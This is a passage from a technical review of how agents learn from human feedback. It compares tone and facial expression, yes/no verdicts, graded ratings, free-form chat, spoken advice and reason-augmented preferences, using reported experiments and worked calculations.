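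Liu and colleagues tested five text models, which could not hear the user's voice, with and without a label after each turn stating whether the user was satisfied with the recommendation. The correct label raised the models' success rate by 36.8 percentage points when the problem showed only in the user's tone, and by 6.3 points when the user put it into words. They also tested two models that accept audio.

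| Assistant | Information it received | Success when need showed only in tone | Success when need was stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five text models | Transcript | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Five text models | Transcript and correct label | 63.7% | 72.7% |
| Two audio models | Transcript | 14.3% | 52.3% |
| Two audio models | Transcript and sound | 15.1% | 49.8% |
| Two audio models | Transcript and the model's own label, inferred from the sound | 39.6% | 51.1% |
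| Two audio models | Transcript and correct label | 40.5% | 50.0% |

The 36.8-point gain reflects the value of being told about the user's doubt, since these models never had to detect it. Knowing when the user was unsure accounts for only part of the gain. In a smaller test with 48 scenarios, the text models succeeded 34.8% of the time without labels and 68.1% with correct ones. A label that always described the user as unsatisfied raised success to 53.3%, more than half of that improvement, even though a constant label contains no information about tone. The models tended to settle too early on a poor option, and any warning made them more cautious.

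Sound by itself barely helped the audio models, although one of them could recognize doubt. In a separate test, that model correctly judged whether the user was satisfied in 85% of clips, compared with 92% for human listeners. It used this ability only when Liu and colleagues first made it write down whether the user sounded satisfied. They did not ask the models to make the same judgement from the transcript alone, so some of the improvement may come from the extra step rather than the sound.

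The assistant could tell from a hesitant voice that something was wrong, but not what. It had to ask, and the user then explained in words. With correct labels, the text models uncovered all three needs in 30% of conversations, up from 3%. Their success rate was 63.7%, close to the 66.4% they achieved without labels when the user stated the problem. A learner that cannot ask questions, as in most yes/no experiments, would learn much less from the same hesitation.

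### Choosing the next action or changing the policy

Nico and the taxi changed their behaviour for the rest of training because of what they detected in a voice or face. Tone affected what HEAR and the Hear2Act assistants did in the current task, but the next user would get the same system as before. HEAR had finished training on recorded demonstrations before the test, and Liu and colleagues did no training at all. The HEAR and Hear2Act results show that a model can respond to tone, but not whether people could use tone to train one.

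Responding to a person's voice or face is easier in some ways than learning from it, because the context usually makes clear what the person means. "Yes?" refers to the bottle the robot is holding. A learner has to work out which past action caused a frown, and EMPATHIC's viewers tended to react anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it. Mistakes also last longer in training. A robot that mishears "Yes?" picks the wrong bottle once and may hear another objection, but if it also learns from the mistake, it may choose the wrong bottle again in future.

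A learner can reduce errors by combining many reactions. If a program interprets tone correctly 85% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five readings will be right 97% of the time. But repetition does not correct consistent errors, such as those caused by a teacher who smiles when annoyed.

### Which omissions these signals can fill

Of the four omissions, tone and expression seem best suited to supplying size, but the evidence is mixed. The Atari player's pitch varied with the points scored, whereas the taxi viewers reacted alike to losses of $1 and $5. The timing of a reaction can narrow its target to a few seconds of behaviour. Tone and expression mostly can't supply the reason or the remedy, because a frown explains a mistake no better than a bare "no" does.

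A teacher's doubt determines how much weight a verdict deserves, though it is not one of the four omissions. Suppose yes and no are equally common, and a teacher who sounds confident half the time is right in 90% of confident verdicts and 60% of hesitant ones. A learner that ignores tone receives verdicts that are right 75% of the time and carry 0.19 bits each, by the formula in the section on theory. If it can tell the two tones apart, the average rises to 0.28 bits, about 50% more, because it can rely on the confident verdicts and nearly disregard the hesitant ones. This requires no extra effort from the teacher.

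### Differences between people, and the cost of calibration

People express approval in different ways, and listeners often disagree about what they hear. In *Representation of perceived prosodic similarity of conversational feedback*, listeners heard three recordings of the same short response, such as "yeah" or "okay", and picked the two that sounded most alike. All three listeners chose the same pair for 41% of the sets recorded by a single voice actor and 33% of those taken from many speakers' phone calls. By chance, all three would have agreed 11% of the time. Even when all three agreed, average pitch, which the Atari experiment relied on, identified their pair less than half the time.

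The meaning of an expression can also depend on culture and context. EMPATHIC's viewers were 18 to 28 years old and mostly computer science students, so the study can't show how well its network would interpret other people's expressions. Its researchers warn that such a model may work better for some groups than for others and expect that training it on a particular person would improve it.

Kim and Scassellati did this by training the classifier on their tutor's voice. The drawback is that each new teacher must first provide examples whose meaning is already known. A robot could collect them by deliberately making good and bad moves in a simple game, but this takes time, and natural reactions are attractive partly because they require no extra work from the teacher. The calibration may also go out of date, since Kim and colleagues found that teachers' voices change with the learner's past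 performance.

### Reactions outside the laboratory

EMPATHIC's viewers sat in an isolated room with nothing to do but watch the taxi. In a Robohub (2025) interview, Kate Candon, a doctoral student at Yale, pointed out that the teacher in robot-learning research often gives feedback without taking part in the task. A system for ordinary homes would also have to determine whether a reaction concerns the robot, since somebody cooking next to it may be frowning at a burnt onion.

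Tests with artificial speech also avoid the problem that real users may not express satisfaction or dissatisfaction clearly. Liu and colleagues instructed a speech synthesizer to sound satisfied, hesitant, concerned or frustrated, then checked that two listeners could tell the satisfied clips from the rest. The choice of synthesizer also mattered. With a different one, the audio model they checked recognized only 64% of the clips in which the user was unsatisfied, the ones that should prompt another question.

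Cameras and microphones also collect far more about a person than a button does. EMPATHIC warns that a company could record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without consent, infer their views on sensitive topics and use the results to persuade them. People who know that a robot adapts to their faces could also manipulate it, which might be dangerous in a busy hospital corridor. Liu and colleagues recommend that an assistant treat a doubtful tone as a reason to ask a question, never as permission to override what the user has said.

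## Comparisons of yes/no feedback with graded ratings

In a direct comparison with 90 teachers, a robot learned better from graded ratings than from yes/no feedback, but only after a program had adjusted the ratings for how each teacher used the scale. A rating of 2 out of 10 shows how bad the teacher thought the behavior was, but like a "no", it leaves out which action the teacher meant, why it was bad and what to do instead. Such comparisons therefore mainly test how much it helps to know how good or bad the behavior was.

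### Ninety teachers and the same 100 clips

In 2023 Yu and colleagues paid 90 online workers to judge a humanoid robot as it reached for a green button and tried to press it. Half clicked "good" or "bad" after each clip, and the other half chose a number from 0 to 10. The researchers left out negative numbers because a minus sign would have encouraged raters to separate good from bad, giving numeric ratings an unfair advantage over good/bad clicks.

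Each clip lasted three seconds and showed one movement. The 100 clips made up six attempts by a partly trained robot, three of them successful. The whole set then played again in the same order, but nobody told the workers it was a repeat. Three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand did not notice the repetition.

Rating took hardly any longer than clicking "good" or "bad". Sessions averaged 29 minutes 56 seconds with ratings and 29 minutes 22 seconds with yes/no, but about ten minutes of that was video, so a small difference in the time per answer could be hard to see. A quick, crude signal can beat a slow, detailed one, so Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How many bits per rating?*, proposed comparing rating scales by "preference bits per second". They found that coarse scales such as thumbs up and down gave users of recommender systems less useful predictions, although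 earlier research had found such scales faster to use.

### How often teachers agreed with themselves

On average, yes/no teachers repeated their verdict on a clip 76.3% of the time. Raters repeated the exact number only 25.2% of the time, but came within one point 58.2% of the time and within two points 77.7% of the time. Yu and colleagues conclude that ratings are less consistent than yes/no feedback if they have to match exactly, and that the difference disappears if small mismatches are allowed.

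Many teachers also changed their standards. Between the two sessions, the average feedback moved by more than 5% of the scale for 33 of the 45 yes/no teachers and 41 of the 45 raters, and more teachers became generous than strict. In the experiment with the virtual dog, teachers' standards depended on how the dog had behaved before, but in this experiment the robot did the same things in both sessions. Teachers can therefore shift their standards even when the learner has not improved.

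### Calculation: the error rate behind 76.3%

The self-agreement figure gives a rough estimate of how much information each yes/no answer carried. Suppose every teacher has a settled opinion of each clip but gives the wrong answer with probability e, equally often in both directions and independently each time. The two answers then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.763

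The solution is e ≈ 0.14, so about one answer in seven is wrong. If yes and no are equally common, each answer carries 1 − H(e) ≈ 0.42 bits of information, out of a maximum of one bit.

This estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. The true error rate could be higher, because a teacher who approves the same bad movement twice looks consistent. It could also be lower, because a teacher who deliberately became stricter looks inconsistent even if they meant both answers. The shifts in average verdicts suggest that this happened often.

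### Calculation: how much agreement chance would produce

Raw percentages cannot show which kind of feedback is more consistent, because people who answered at random would agree with themselves far more often on some measures than on others. With two equally common values, random answers match half the time. With eleven equally common ratings, they match exactly in 11 of 121 combinations and come within two points in 49 of 121. The last column of the table shows where the observed agreement falls on a scale from chance to perfect agreement.

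| Measure | Observed agreement | Agreement by chance | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 76.3% | 50% | 53% |
| Ratings, exact match | 25.2% | 9% | 18% |
| Ratings, within one point | 58.2% | 26% | 44% |
| Ratings, within two points | 77.7% | 40% | 63% |

On these assumptions, ratings within two points are more consistent than yes/no feedback, although the raw percentages are almost equal. The result reverses if raters avoid low ratings. If they used only 5 to 10, random ratings would fall within two points of each other 67% of the time, and the last figure in the table would drop to 33%. A two-point tolerance also counts a 4 and a 6 as agreement, even though the teacher may have gone from disapproval to approval.

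In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had 16 students rate translations from 1 to 5 and 14 others choose the better of two translations. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Students agreed with their own earlier answers at 0.40 for ratings and 0.51 for choices, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agreement between students was similarly low for both, at 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for choices. The figure for ratings rose to 0.28 when the researchers rescaled each student's scores to the same average and spread, so some of the disagreement came only from students using the scale differently.

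The result was clearer in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where five experts agreed with each other more when they compared two paintings than when they scored one, for nearly every combination of painting type and quality judged. Both studies compared ratings with preferences, so neither shows how consistent an absolute "yes" or "no" would have been.

### Differences between teachers

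Yu and colleagues also tested whether teachers differed in their patterns of answers. On average, a yes/no teacher differed significantly from 58% of the other yes/no teachers, while a teacher who gave graded ratings differed significantly from 84% of the others who did.

This test compared how two people's answers were distributed overall, not how they judged particular clips. Two raters who rank every clip identically will look different if one uses the numbers 3 to 6 and the other uses 6 to 9, while two yes/no teachers who each approve half the clips will look alike even if they disagree about every one. The result therefore shows that people use a rating scale differently, which a learning program has to allow for, but it doesn't show that raters disagree more than yes/no teachers about what the robot should do.

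The researchers then checked how closely the feedback followed three quantities that algorithms try to learn from it: the advantage for COACH, a rescaled Q-value for TAMER and the ranking of the possible actions for policy shaping. They found no significant difference between yes/no feedback and graded ratings for any of the three (p = 0.81, 0.97 and 0.75). This result doesn't support the common belief that ratings are too noisy to use, though it also doesn't prove that the two kinds of feedback are equally good.

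Graded ratings brought no detectable gain over yes/no feedback here, even though the measure, a rank correlation, if anything favoured ratings. A signal with only two values cannot reproduce a detailed ranking. When the actions have many different values, even a perfect yes/no teacher who approves exactly half of them reaches a correlation of only about 0.87, while a perfect rater can come closer to 1.

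### How STEADY adjusts the ratings

Yu and colleagues suspected that the ratings contained useful information that learning algorithms were using incorrectly. A 6 may be praise from a strict teacher and criticism from a generous one. Their program STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics) sorts each teacher's ratings into a positive and a negative group and gives each rating a weight. It uses only the ratings, with no information about the task.

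1. STEADY puts each of the first 20 ratings in the positive group if it is above the average and in the negative group otherwise.
2. For each new rating, it tries both groups and keeps the choice that leaves them further apart. It measures the distance by how far the ratings in one group would have to move, on average, to match the other group.
3. It calculates a weight, which the researchers call a confidence degree. Let A be the share of the rating's own group that lies between the two groups' averages, and B the share that lies between the group's average and the new rating. The weight is 1 + A + B if the rating lies on the far side of its group's average from the other group, and 1 − A + B if it lies on the near side.
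4. If the rating could plausibly belong to either group (it is within three standard deviations of both averages), STEADY usually swaps the lowest positive rating with the highest negative one to reduce the overlap.
5. The learner receives the weight with a plus sign for a positive rating and a minus sign for a negative one.

For example, if A is 0.4, an emphatic rating with B = 0.3 gets a weight of 1.7, and a lukewarm one with B = 0.1 gets 0.7. Oddly, the formula for lukewarm ratings gives the most doubtful ones more weight than slightly doubtful ones, because B grows as a rating approaches the other group. The formula may be misprinted, so anyone reusing the method should check it.

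### What the robot learned

The researchers trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's feedback, then ran each agent ten times on the real robot. Scores could range from −50 to 14, including 10 points for pressing the button. They also tried two simpler ways to turn ratings into yes and no. The table gives each average relative to yes/no feedback, calculated from the differences Yu and colleagues report.

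| Feedback | Average score relative to yes/no |
|---|---|
| Ratings adjusted by STEADY | +4.22 |
| Yes/no | 0 |
| Ratings turned into "yes" if above 5 | −0.77 |
| Ratings with 5 subtracted | −0.90 |
| Ratings turned into "yes" if above the teacher's recent average | −1.85 |

STEADY's lead over each of the others was statistically significant. A gain of 4.22 points is about what the robot would get by pressing the button in four more runs out of ten, if nothing else changed.

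### Was the comparison fair?

The experiment filtered the ratings but passed the yes/no answers to the learner unchanged. Yes/no teachers also differ in generosity, and a program could correct for this by subtracting each teacher's average. For a teacher who says "yes" 90% of the time, each "yes" would count as +0.1 and each "no" as −0.9. The experiment did not include this correction, so it compares filtered ratings with unfiltered yes/no answers.

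This study's fairest test of whether the size of a rating helps training compares two ways of using the same people's ratings. One agent received each rating minus 5, which showed how good or bad the teacher thought the movement was. The other received only whether the rating was above 5. The first agent did slightly worse, by an average of just 0.13 points, so the size of the ratings didn't help in this raw form.

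STEADY may have made the size of ratings useful, but it also changed which ratings counted as positive. If a generous teacher gives 6 to poor movements and 9 to good ones, a cut-off at 5 turns every rating into a "yes", while STEADY can treat the 6 as a "no". Some or all of its gain could come from a better cut-off. The weak result for ratings compared with the teacher's recent average suggests that changing the cut-off is not enough by itself, but that method also labels many good movements bad when they come in a run. A version of STEADY that kept its labels and set every weight to 1 would separate the two effects.

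The researchers also used the same 45 raters to develop STEADY and to test it, so its advantage might be smaller with new teachers. The task was short and simple, and the teachers watched recordings instead of a robot that responded to them.

Still, ratings have the advantage that researchers can adjust them afterwards. If a generous teacher clicks "good" both for behaviour they would have rated 6 and for behaviour they would have rated 9, no filter can separate the two later. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of how people rate text and speech, makes a similar case for collecting continuous ratings of audio. Listeners cannot hear two long clips side by side, so the order affects their judgement, and researchers can correct for this afterwards only if they have more than a binary answer. The study also warns that a cut-off chosen for text may misclassify ratings of audio.

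### Ratings given while the agent learns

In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) had 50 people train agents live in a bowling game and two maze games. Teachers gave feedback by moving a mouse along a continuous scale. In the maze games, these agents succeeded up to 40 percentage points more often than agents trained with separate positive and negative signals using Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER.

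The gap between GUIDE and Deep TAMER does not isolate the effect of the graded scale. GUIDE's agents also received the game's own reward for reaching the goal, which the Deep TAMER agents did not, and the two methods used the feedback differently. Teachers with a mouse also gave feedback at every step, so their agents received more of it.

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) found from recordings of live ratings that the same teacher often rated nearly identical stretches of play very differently at different times. They therefore compared only ratings from the same five seconds, assuming that a teacher's standard changes little in that time, and treated differences smaller than 5% of the scale as no preference. They then replaced the teacher with a reward model trained on these comparisons.

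With the 15 teachers who scored highest on cognitive tests, this beat learning from the ratings directly in all three games. With all 50, it did slightly worse than direct ratings in one maze game. Results improved when the 50 teachers' models voted on each comparison, and improved further when the learner received the share of votes rather than only the winner. A vote of 26 to 24 and a vote of 50 to 0 have the same winner, but the second is much stronger evidence. A group of teachers can therefore convey something like the size of a difference, even if each gives only a two-way answer.

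### Simulated teachers with six kinds of feedback

Researchers can use simulated teachers to compare many kinds of feedback under the same conditions, because a program can calculate each teacher's feedback from the true reward. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* compared six kinds this way on ten tasks, including running, swimming, moving an object with a robot arm and driving in traffic. The six were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions. A model learned to predict reward from about 10,000 pieces of each kind of feedback, and an agent then trained on its predictions.

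Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally worked best, though demonstrations worked better in the swimming task. Agents trained on some kinds of feedback matched an expert agent in three tasks, but in others, such as swimming and a four-legged walking task, agents did much worse than with the true reward. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions. With less feedback, comparisons still worked relatively well, while ratings and descriptions became noticeably less effective.

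The study had no yes/no condition, so it does not show what a teacher loses by going from ten values to two. Makarov (2024) came closer to testing this in *The Role of Feedback Variety in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where adding the strength of each preference raised the average score in nine of 12 comparisons with simulated teachers.

The success of descriptions also has limited relevance to human explanation. A simulated description was a number attached to a typical combination of situation and action, such as a certain posture and movement of the legs, and it contained no reasons. A rating covered up to 50 steps, and the learner had to work out which of them the rating reflected. Descriptions may therefore have done better because they specified the target more precisely.

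### Hints about how to improve

*CueLearner* tested feedback about the direction of a correction instead of its size. Teachers gave hints such as "more to the left", and a neural network learned from them to predict which way, and how far, each action should change. During training, the program repeatedly corrected the agent's choice until further corrections became negligible. The agent followed the corrected choices in every second attempt and explored by itself in the others.

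In a billiards game, 500 to 1,000 hints from a simulated teacher cut the training needed by about a third. It took five times as many good/bad labels to achieve the same reduction. For a four-legged robot finding its way past obstacles, 350 to 500 hints were enough, while almost ten times as many good/bad labels were needed.

Part of this gap comes from the rule for saying "good". The simulated teacher approved a shot only if it was within 5 degrees of the right direction, and a step only if it was within 20 degrees. The researchers chose these limits because they worked best. If the actions point in random directions, only 3% of shots and 11% of steps earn approval, so each verdict carries about 0.18 bits for a shot and 0.50 bits for a step. A hint to turn clockwise or counterclockwise carries about one bit, because the two directions are equally likely. As in the search for the charging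 dock, a teacher who said "yes" to every improvement could have told the learner more.

The researchers also gave hints themselves, choosing between "already optimal", "clockwise" and "counterclockwise". They produced 500 hints in under 40 minutes, and the resulting policy steered a real robot through several obstacle courses. They did not repeat this test with yes/no feedback, so the savings of five and ten times apply only to simulated teachers who never gave a wrong hint.

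Hints worked well for small adjustments. One robot had passed obstacles on either side equally often, but after about 500 hints it used the side its teacher preferred 96% of the time. Hints did not help a robot adapt to a building with narrow corridors and doorways, where it needed to change direction by more than 60 degrees.

Even with a finer scale or a directional hint, that robot could not have learned why its teacher preferred one side, so it had no way to predict when the preference would stop applying. To test how much reasons help, an experimenter would have to let some teachers explain their preferences, give the learner a way to use the explanations, and change the circumstances after training.

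## Studies in which teachers speak freely

When teachers can say anything, they tell agents which behaviour they mean, why they object to it and what to do instead, and agents can learn from this. It is harder to tell how much is lost by restricting teachers to yes or no, because the teachers who speak freely in these studies usually differ from yes/no teachers in other ways too, such as how much they say or which algorithm processes their feedback.

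### A collecting game with a chat box

Sumers and colleagues put 208 online workers into 104 pairs. In each pair, a learner steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes while a teacher watched. Each object was worth between −10 and 10 points, and only the teacher could see the values. Colour determined whether an object added or subtracted points, and shape determined how many. For one pair, pink squares might be worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles 1 to 3, while other pairs had different combinations.

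Each pair played ten levels. Every level had 20 new objects, five in each corner, and the learner had eight seconds to collect some, only enough time to reach one corner. The teacher could then type as many messages as they liked, with no time limit. The learner's score determined the bonus, so both had a reason to communicate well.

The researchers trained a classifier to sort the messages by type. Evaluative feedback, such as "Keep it up excellent", appeared in 63% of the 1,040 episodes. Descriptive feedback, such as "I think Yellow is bad", appeared in 34%, and directive feedback, such as "Top left would have been better", in 6%. Some episodes contained more than one type.

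Even when teachers could say anything, they mostly judged what the learner had done. But they described the valuable objects early in the game and moved to praise as their learners improved. When learners did badly on the sixth level, teachers went back to describing the objects. A rule that allowed only "yes" and "no" would therefore have limited these teachers most at the start, when the learner knew least, and little once they had nothing left to explain.

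Directive feedback was probably rare because it was hard to give. A learner could collect 124 different combinations of objects on each level, so typing "pink squares are good" was easier than spelling out the best one.

### Splitting a message into sentiment and target

Sumers and colleagues reduced each chat message to a sentiment (how positive or negative it is) and a target (the features it concerns) so a program could learn from the messages. The game has nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape.

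The sentiment comes from a standard program for analysing social media posts, with its output stretched to run from −30 to 30. "Keep it up excellent" scores +17 and "Not a good move" scores −10. The target depends on the type of message:

- For evaluative feedback, it is every feature of the objects the learner has just collected.
- For directive feedback, it is every feature of the objects in the corner that the teacher names.
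- For descriptive feedback, it is only the features that the teacher mentions.

The program gives each target feature a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It then assumes that

sentiment = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f₉w₉ + noise

where each f is a feature's weight in the message and each w is the value the teacher places on that feature, which the learner has to work out. It starts with an estimate of 0 for every w and a variance of 25, meaning that each value probably lies between −10 and 10. The noise has a variance of 0.5. Bayes' rule then updates the estimates after each message.

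### Worked example: "Good job" and "Pink squares are good"

Suppose a message has a sentiment of 15, and it is the first the learner has received. For a feature with weight f, the update is

K = 25f / (25 · Σf² + 0.5)

new estimate = 15K

new variance = 25 − 25fK

If the learner has collected three kinds of object in equal numbers and the teacher types "Good job", each feature has f = 1/3. Then Σf² is also 1/3, and K = 8.33 / 8.83 = 0.943. If the teacher instead types "Pink squares are good", that feature has f = 1, and K = 25 / 25.5 = 0.980.

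| Message | Features it concerns | New estimate for pink squares | New variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good job" | Pink squares and two others | 14.2 | 17.1 |
| "Pink squares are good" | Pink squares | 14.7 | 0.49 |

The learner's estimates are almost the same after the description and after the praise, but they are much less certain after the praise. The 95% margin of error for the value of pink squares is 1.4 points after the description and 8.1 points after the praise.

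From the praise, the learner now has a precise estimate of the average value of the three features, with a variance of only 0.47. It cannot tell how much each feature contributes to that average. This does no harm if the next level offers the same mixture, but it matters if the learner has to choose between pink squares and one of the others.

The difference would disappear if the learner had collected only pink squares. "Good job" would then have the same target as the description and produce the same update. An agent that receives only verdicts can therefore recover some of the missing target by changing one thing at a time, but this takes more attempts.

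"Good job" also conveys more in this model than a "yes" could. The program converts the words into an exact degree of approval, so the message carries about 2.1 bits, compared with about 2.8 for the description. Evaluative messages in this study are therefore more like graded ratings than yes/no feedback.

### How well the programs learned

The researchers built three learners. The "literal" one follows the rules above. The "pragmatic" one also assumes that a remark with no detectable sentiment, such as "pink circles", is a recommendation, and that features the teacher leaves out are probably not worth collecting. The third is a small neural network that learned from the recorded games to predict a teacher's values directly.

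The researchers then paired each of 148 new people with one of the three programs. The scores below are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds of learning. The last column shows how the programs scored when they learned from descriptive messages that the researchers drew at random from the original games.

| Learner | Live, with new teachers | Replayed descriptive messages |
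|---|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 | 40.6 |
| Neural network | 35.0 | 53.2 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 | 58.2 |
| Human | 44.3 | – |

The pragmatic program nearly matched the human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score after each level. It also beat the literal program by 17.6 points on descriptive messages. Much of the information in a description therefore comes from what the teacher chose not to mention, as Jeon and colleagues' theory would suggest. From "pink squares are good", the literal program learns about one feature, while the pragmatic program also learns something about the other eight.

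When the pragmatic program learned from only one type of replayed message, it scored 58.2 with descriptive feedback, 50.4 with evaluative and 31.7 with directive. Directive feedback such as "Top left would have been better" describes a better choice for a level that is already over. The top left corner holds different objects on the next level, so the remark helps only by suggesting that something in that corner was valuable. Since the corner held five objects, the remark is about as vague as "Good job" about which ones it refers to.

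### What the scores cannot separate

The gap of 7.8 points between descriptive and evaluative messages can't be read as the loss from limiting teachers to yes/no feedback, because the comparison has several confounds. The yes/no rule exists to remove most of them.

Teachers could say as much as they liked, so those who described things may have said more. The program also split messages at punctuation marks and learned from each piece separately, so "Great! Excellent! Keep going!" counted as three pieces of evidence. Phrasing mattered too, because the sentiment score depends on word choice as well as the teacher's opinion of the run.

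The program also misread some messages. The classifier for message type scored 0.86 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and the neural network mishandled descriptions of what to avoid, which were rare in its training data. In the live games, the choice between the literal and pragmatic listeners alone made a difference of about 8 points, as large as the difference between descriptive and evaluative messages.

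Teachers also chose which type of message to send. Descriptions came mostly from early levels and praise from later ones, so the two sets of replayed messages followed different runs. People who thought of describing the objects may also have been better teachers in general.

Above all, Sumers and colleagues did not randomly assign any teachers to use only "yes" and "no". The score of 50.4 comes from the verdicts of teachers who were free to say other things, and who often gave verdicts only when a verdict was enough. Teachers limited to "yes" and "no" would have had to use verdicts on the first level too.

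A cleaner experiment would randomly assign teachers to three groups. The first would type freely, the second could type only "yes" or "no", and the third would type freely while a program reduced each message to a "yes" or "no" before passing it to the learner. Comparing the first and third groups would show what the learner loses when it receives only "yes" or "no", and comparing the second and third would show how restricting teachers to those words changes the way they teach.

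### Telling the agent what to do next

Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, compared verdicts with directions and asked teachers how they felt. Their 24 participants each trained two agents by voice, in random order. Each agent had to find an injured person in a small maze with a radiation leak and carry them to the exit. None of the teachers was an expert in machine learning. According to the 2018 version of the paper, Krening and Feigh looked for people without technical backgrounds, including a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran.

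One agent learned from critique, which teachers could phrase as they wished, for example "That's great" or "You're wasting time". Software transcribed the speech, a second program trained on film reviews labelled it positive or negative, and the agent learned from the label by policy shaping. The other agent learned from advice about its next move, and teachers could use only the words "up", "down", "left" and "right". This agent followed the advice immediately, kept going in that direction for a while, and repeated the advised move whenever it returned to the same place.

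People found the advice agent less frustrating (p = 0.005), more intelligent, quicker to respond and clearer in how it used their input. It also earned more reward and took less time to train. People gave about the same number of remarks to each agent (p = 0.26), so these differences were not due to how often they spoke.

A larger vocabulary does not explain the difference in frustration either. The critique agent's teachers could say anything, but the agent kept only whether their words were positive or negative, and these teachers were the more frustrated. Feigh and Krening (2018), in *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning*, quote some of their reasons. One participant "felt powerless to direct future actions", particularly when the agent was about to jump into the radioactive pit. Another wanted to give the agent more complex advice, and a third did not understand how it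 would use their input.

Teachers limited to yes/no feedback are powerless to guide an agent in advance, because they can judge an action only after the agent has taken it. A teacher who speaks freely can warn the agent about a pit before it moves. *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL* (2017) describes an earlier project with the video game Mario Bros., in which Krening, Harrison and colleagues filtered players' explanations and turned remarks such as "don't fall into chasms" into warnings about what not to do.

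Advice did far better in the maze than directive feedback in the collecting game, partly because the tasks differed. The maze never changed, so "right" at a certain corner remained good advice in every later attempt, whereas each new level of the collecting game made the previous level's directions obsolete.

### Was it the advice or the algorithm?

The two agents in the maze used different learning algorithms as well as different feedback. A spoken "right" could steer the advice agent for several steps, while a spoken "good" counted only as evidence about what the critique agent had done. The critique agent also depended on software to recognize unrestricted speech and then judge its tone, and either step could fail.

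Krening and Feigh's simulations suggest that the algorithm accounts for part of the gap. A simulated teacher used the same list of correct moves to give either advice, by naming the correct move, or critique, by judging whether the agent had made it. The agent given advice on 20% of its steps learned faster than the agent given critique on 98%. If an agent starts by choosing at random among four directions, each piece of advice carries 2 bits of information and each critique carries 0.81. At first, the critique agent therefore received about 0.79 bits per step and the advice agent 0.40. Since the advice agent learned faster from about half as much information, it must have used that information more efficiently.

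Feigh and Krening's second study kept the type of feedback the same and varied only how the agent responded. Another 24 people gave spoken directions to four agents, all variants of Q-learning. One followed each direction for five steps, one for a single step, one only some of the time, and one after a two-second delay. Participants found the five-step agent the least frustrating and the delayed agent the most. An agent that responds slowly or unreliably can frustrate teachers even when they can say what it should do next. Some of the frustration with critique may have had the same cause.

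But the effect of a delay depends on the task. In *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues tested similar agents with 24 and then 30 people, who could see only part of a maze and gave directions with the arrow keys. In this task, the agent that obeyed only 60% of the time frustrated people most. The researchers found that a short delay could improve the teacher's experience, and they recommended adding one.

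Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, gave two groups of ten students the same number of signals for helping a simulated car build up enough speed to climb out of a valley. One group judged the car's last action by pressing a key to agree or disagree, and the other named its next action by pressing a key for left or right. Students in both groups could also do nothing.

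Teachers who named the next action used almost twice as many of their opportunities to respond as teachers who judged the car's actions, and their input was more accurate. The task may explain some of this difference, because the researchers had told everyone the solution, which was to accelerate in the direction the car was already moving. An adviser could press the key for that direction, while a judge had half a second to notice what the car had done and compare it with the rule before responding.

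The advice group also rated the car as better at following their input, but this result is weak. Bignold and colleagues set their threshold for significance at p = 0.1146, exactly the value this comparison produced, and the result would not be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. As in the maze, the car carried out directions at once, whereas a verdict only adjusted its reward. The study does show that a signal with two options need not be a verdict, and that people may respond more often when it isn't.

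### Adding a reason to a simple choice

Some researchers keep the simple choice and add words to it. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, did this to stop robots from learning the wrong cause of a preference. In their example, a person who wants a box large enough to hold toys always chooses a large red box over a small blue one, and the robot may conclude that the person likes red.

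If large boxes are always red, a teacher who wants large boxes and a teacher who wants red ones will give identical answers. More choices of the same kind therefore cannot correct an agent that has mistaken one preference for the other. A single remark, such as "because it is larger", could show which the teacher wants.

Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe, represents each robot movement as a vector (a list of numbers) and uses a language model to turn the stated reason into another vector. It then splits the movement's vector into a part along the reason's vector and a part at right angles to it. Training makes the first part account for the person's choice. In the stricter of two versions, training also pushes the second part to give both movements the same reward, so that colour cannot explain the choice.

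In the main test, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. For each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, and the researchers swapped the colours afterwards. The table shows how often each reward model gave the right movement the higher reward after the swap, when the task was to pick up a cube. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training | Two tasks, numerical data | Two tasks, camera images | Four tasks, camera images |
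|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only, each task separately | 54% | 17% | 17% |
| Choices only, all tasks together | 60% | 17% | 53% |
| Choices, with reasons as an additional score | 62% | 29% | 81% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82% | 71% | 96% |

A score of 17% is much worse than guessing and means that the model had learned to follow the colour. Simply adding reasons to the training helped only a little in the two-task tests, so the benefit depends on an algorithm that uses the reason to rule out other explanations. With numerical data and four tasks, ReCouPLe did slightly worse than the other multi-task methods at pulling the larger cube.

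Teachers would not have to explain every choice, because the strict version still scored 78% on picking with numerical data when only a quarter of the pairs came with reasons. Doubling the number of choices per task to 2,000 raised its score from 82% to 91%, while the models without this method improved only slightly.

In these experiments, a program rather than a person made the choices and supplied the reasons. In the cube tasks, it always gave the same correct reason, that the cube is larger. Human teachers may give reasons that are incomplete or that they thought of after choosing. A wrong reason could do more damage than no reason, because ReCouPLe would direct the learning towards it.

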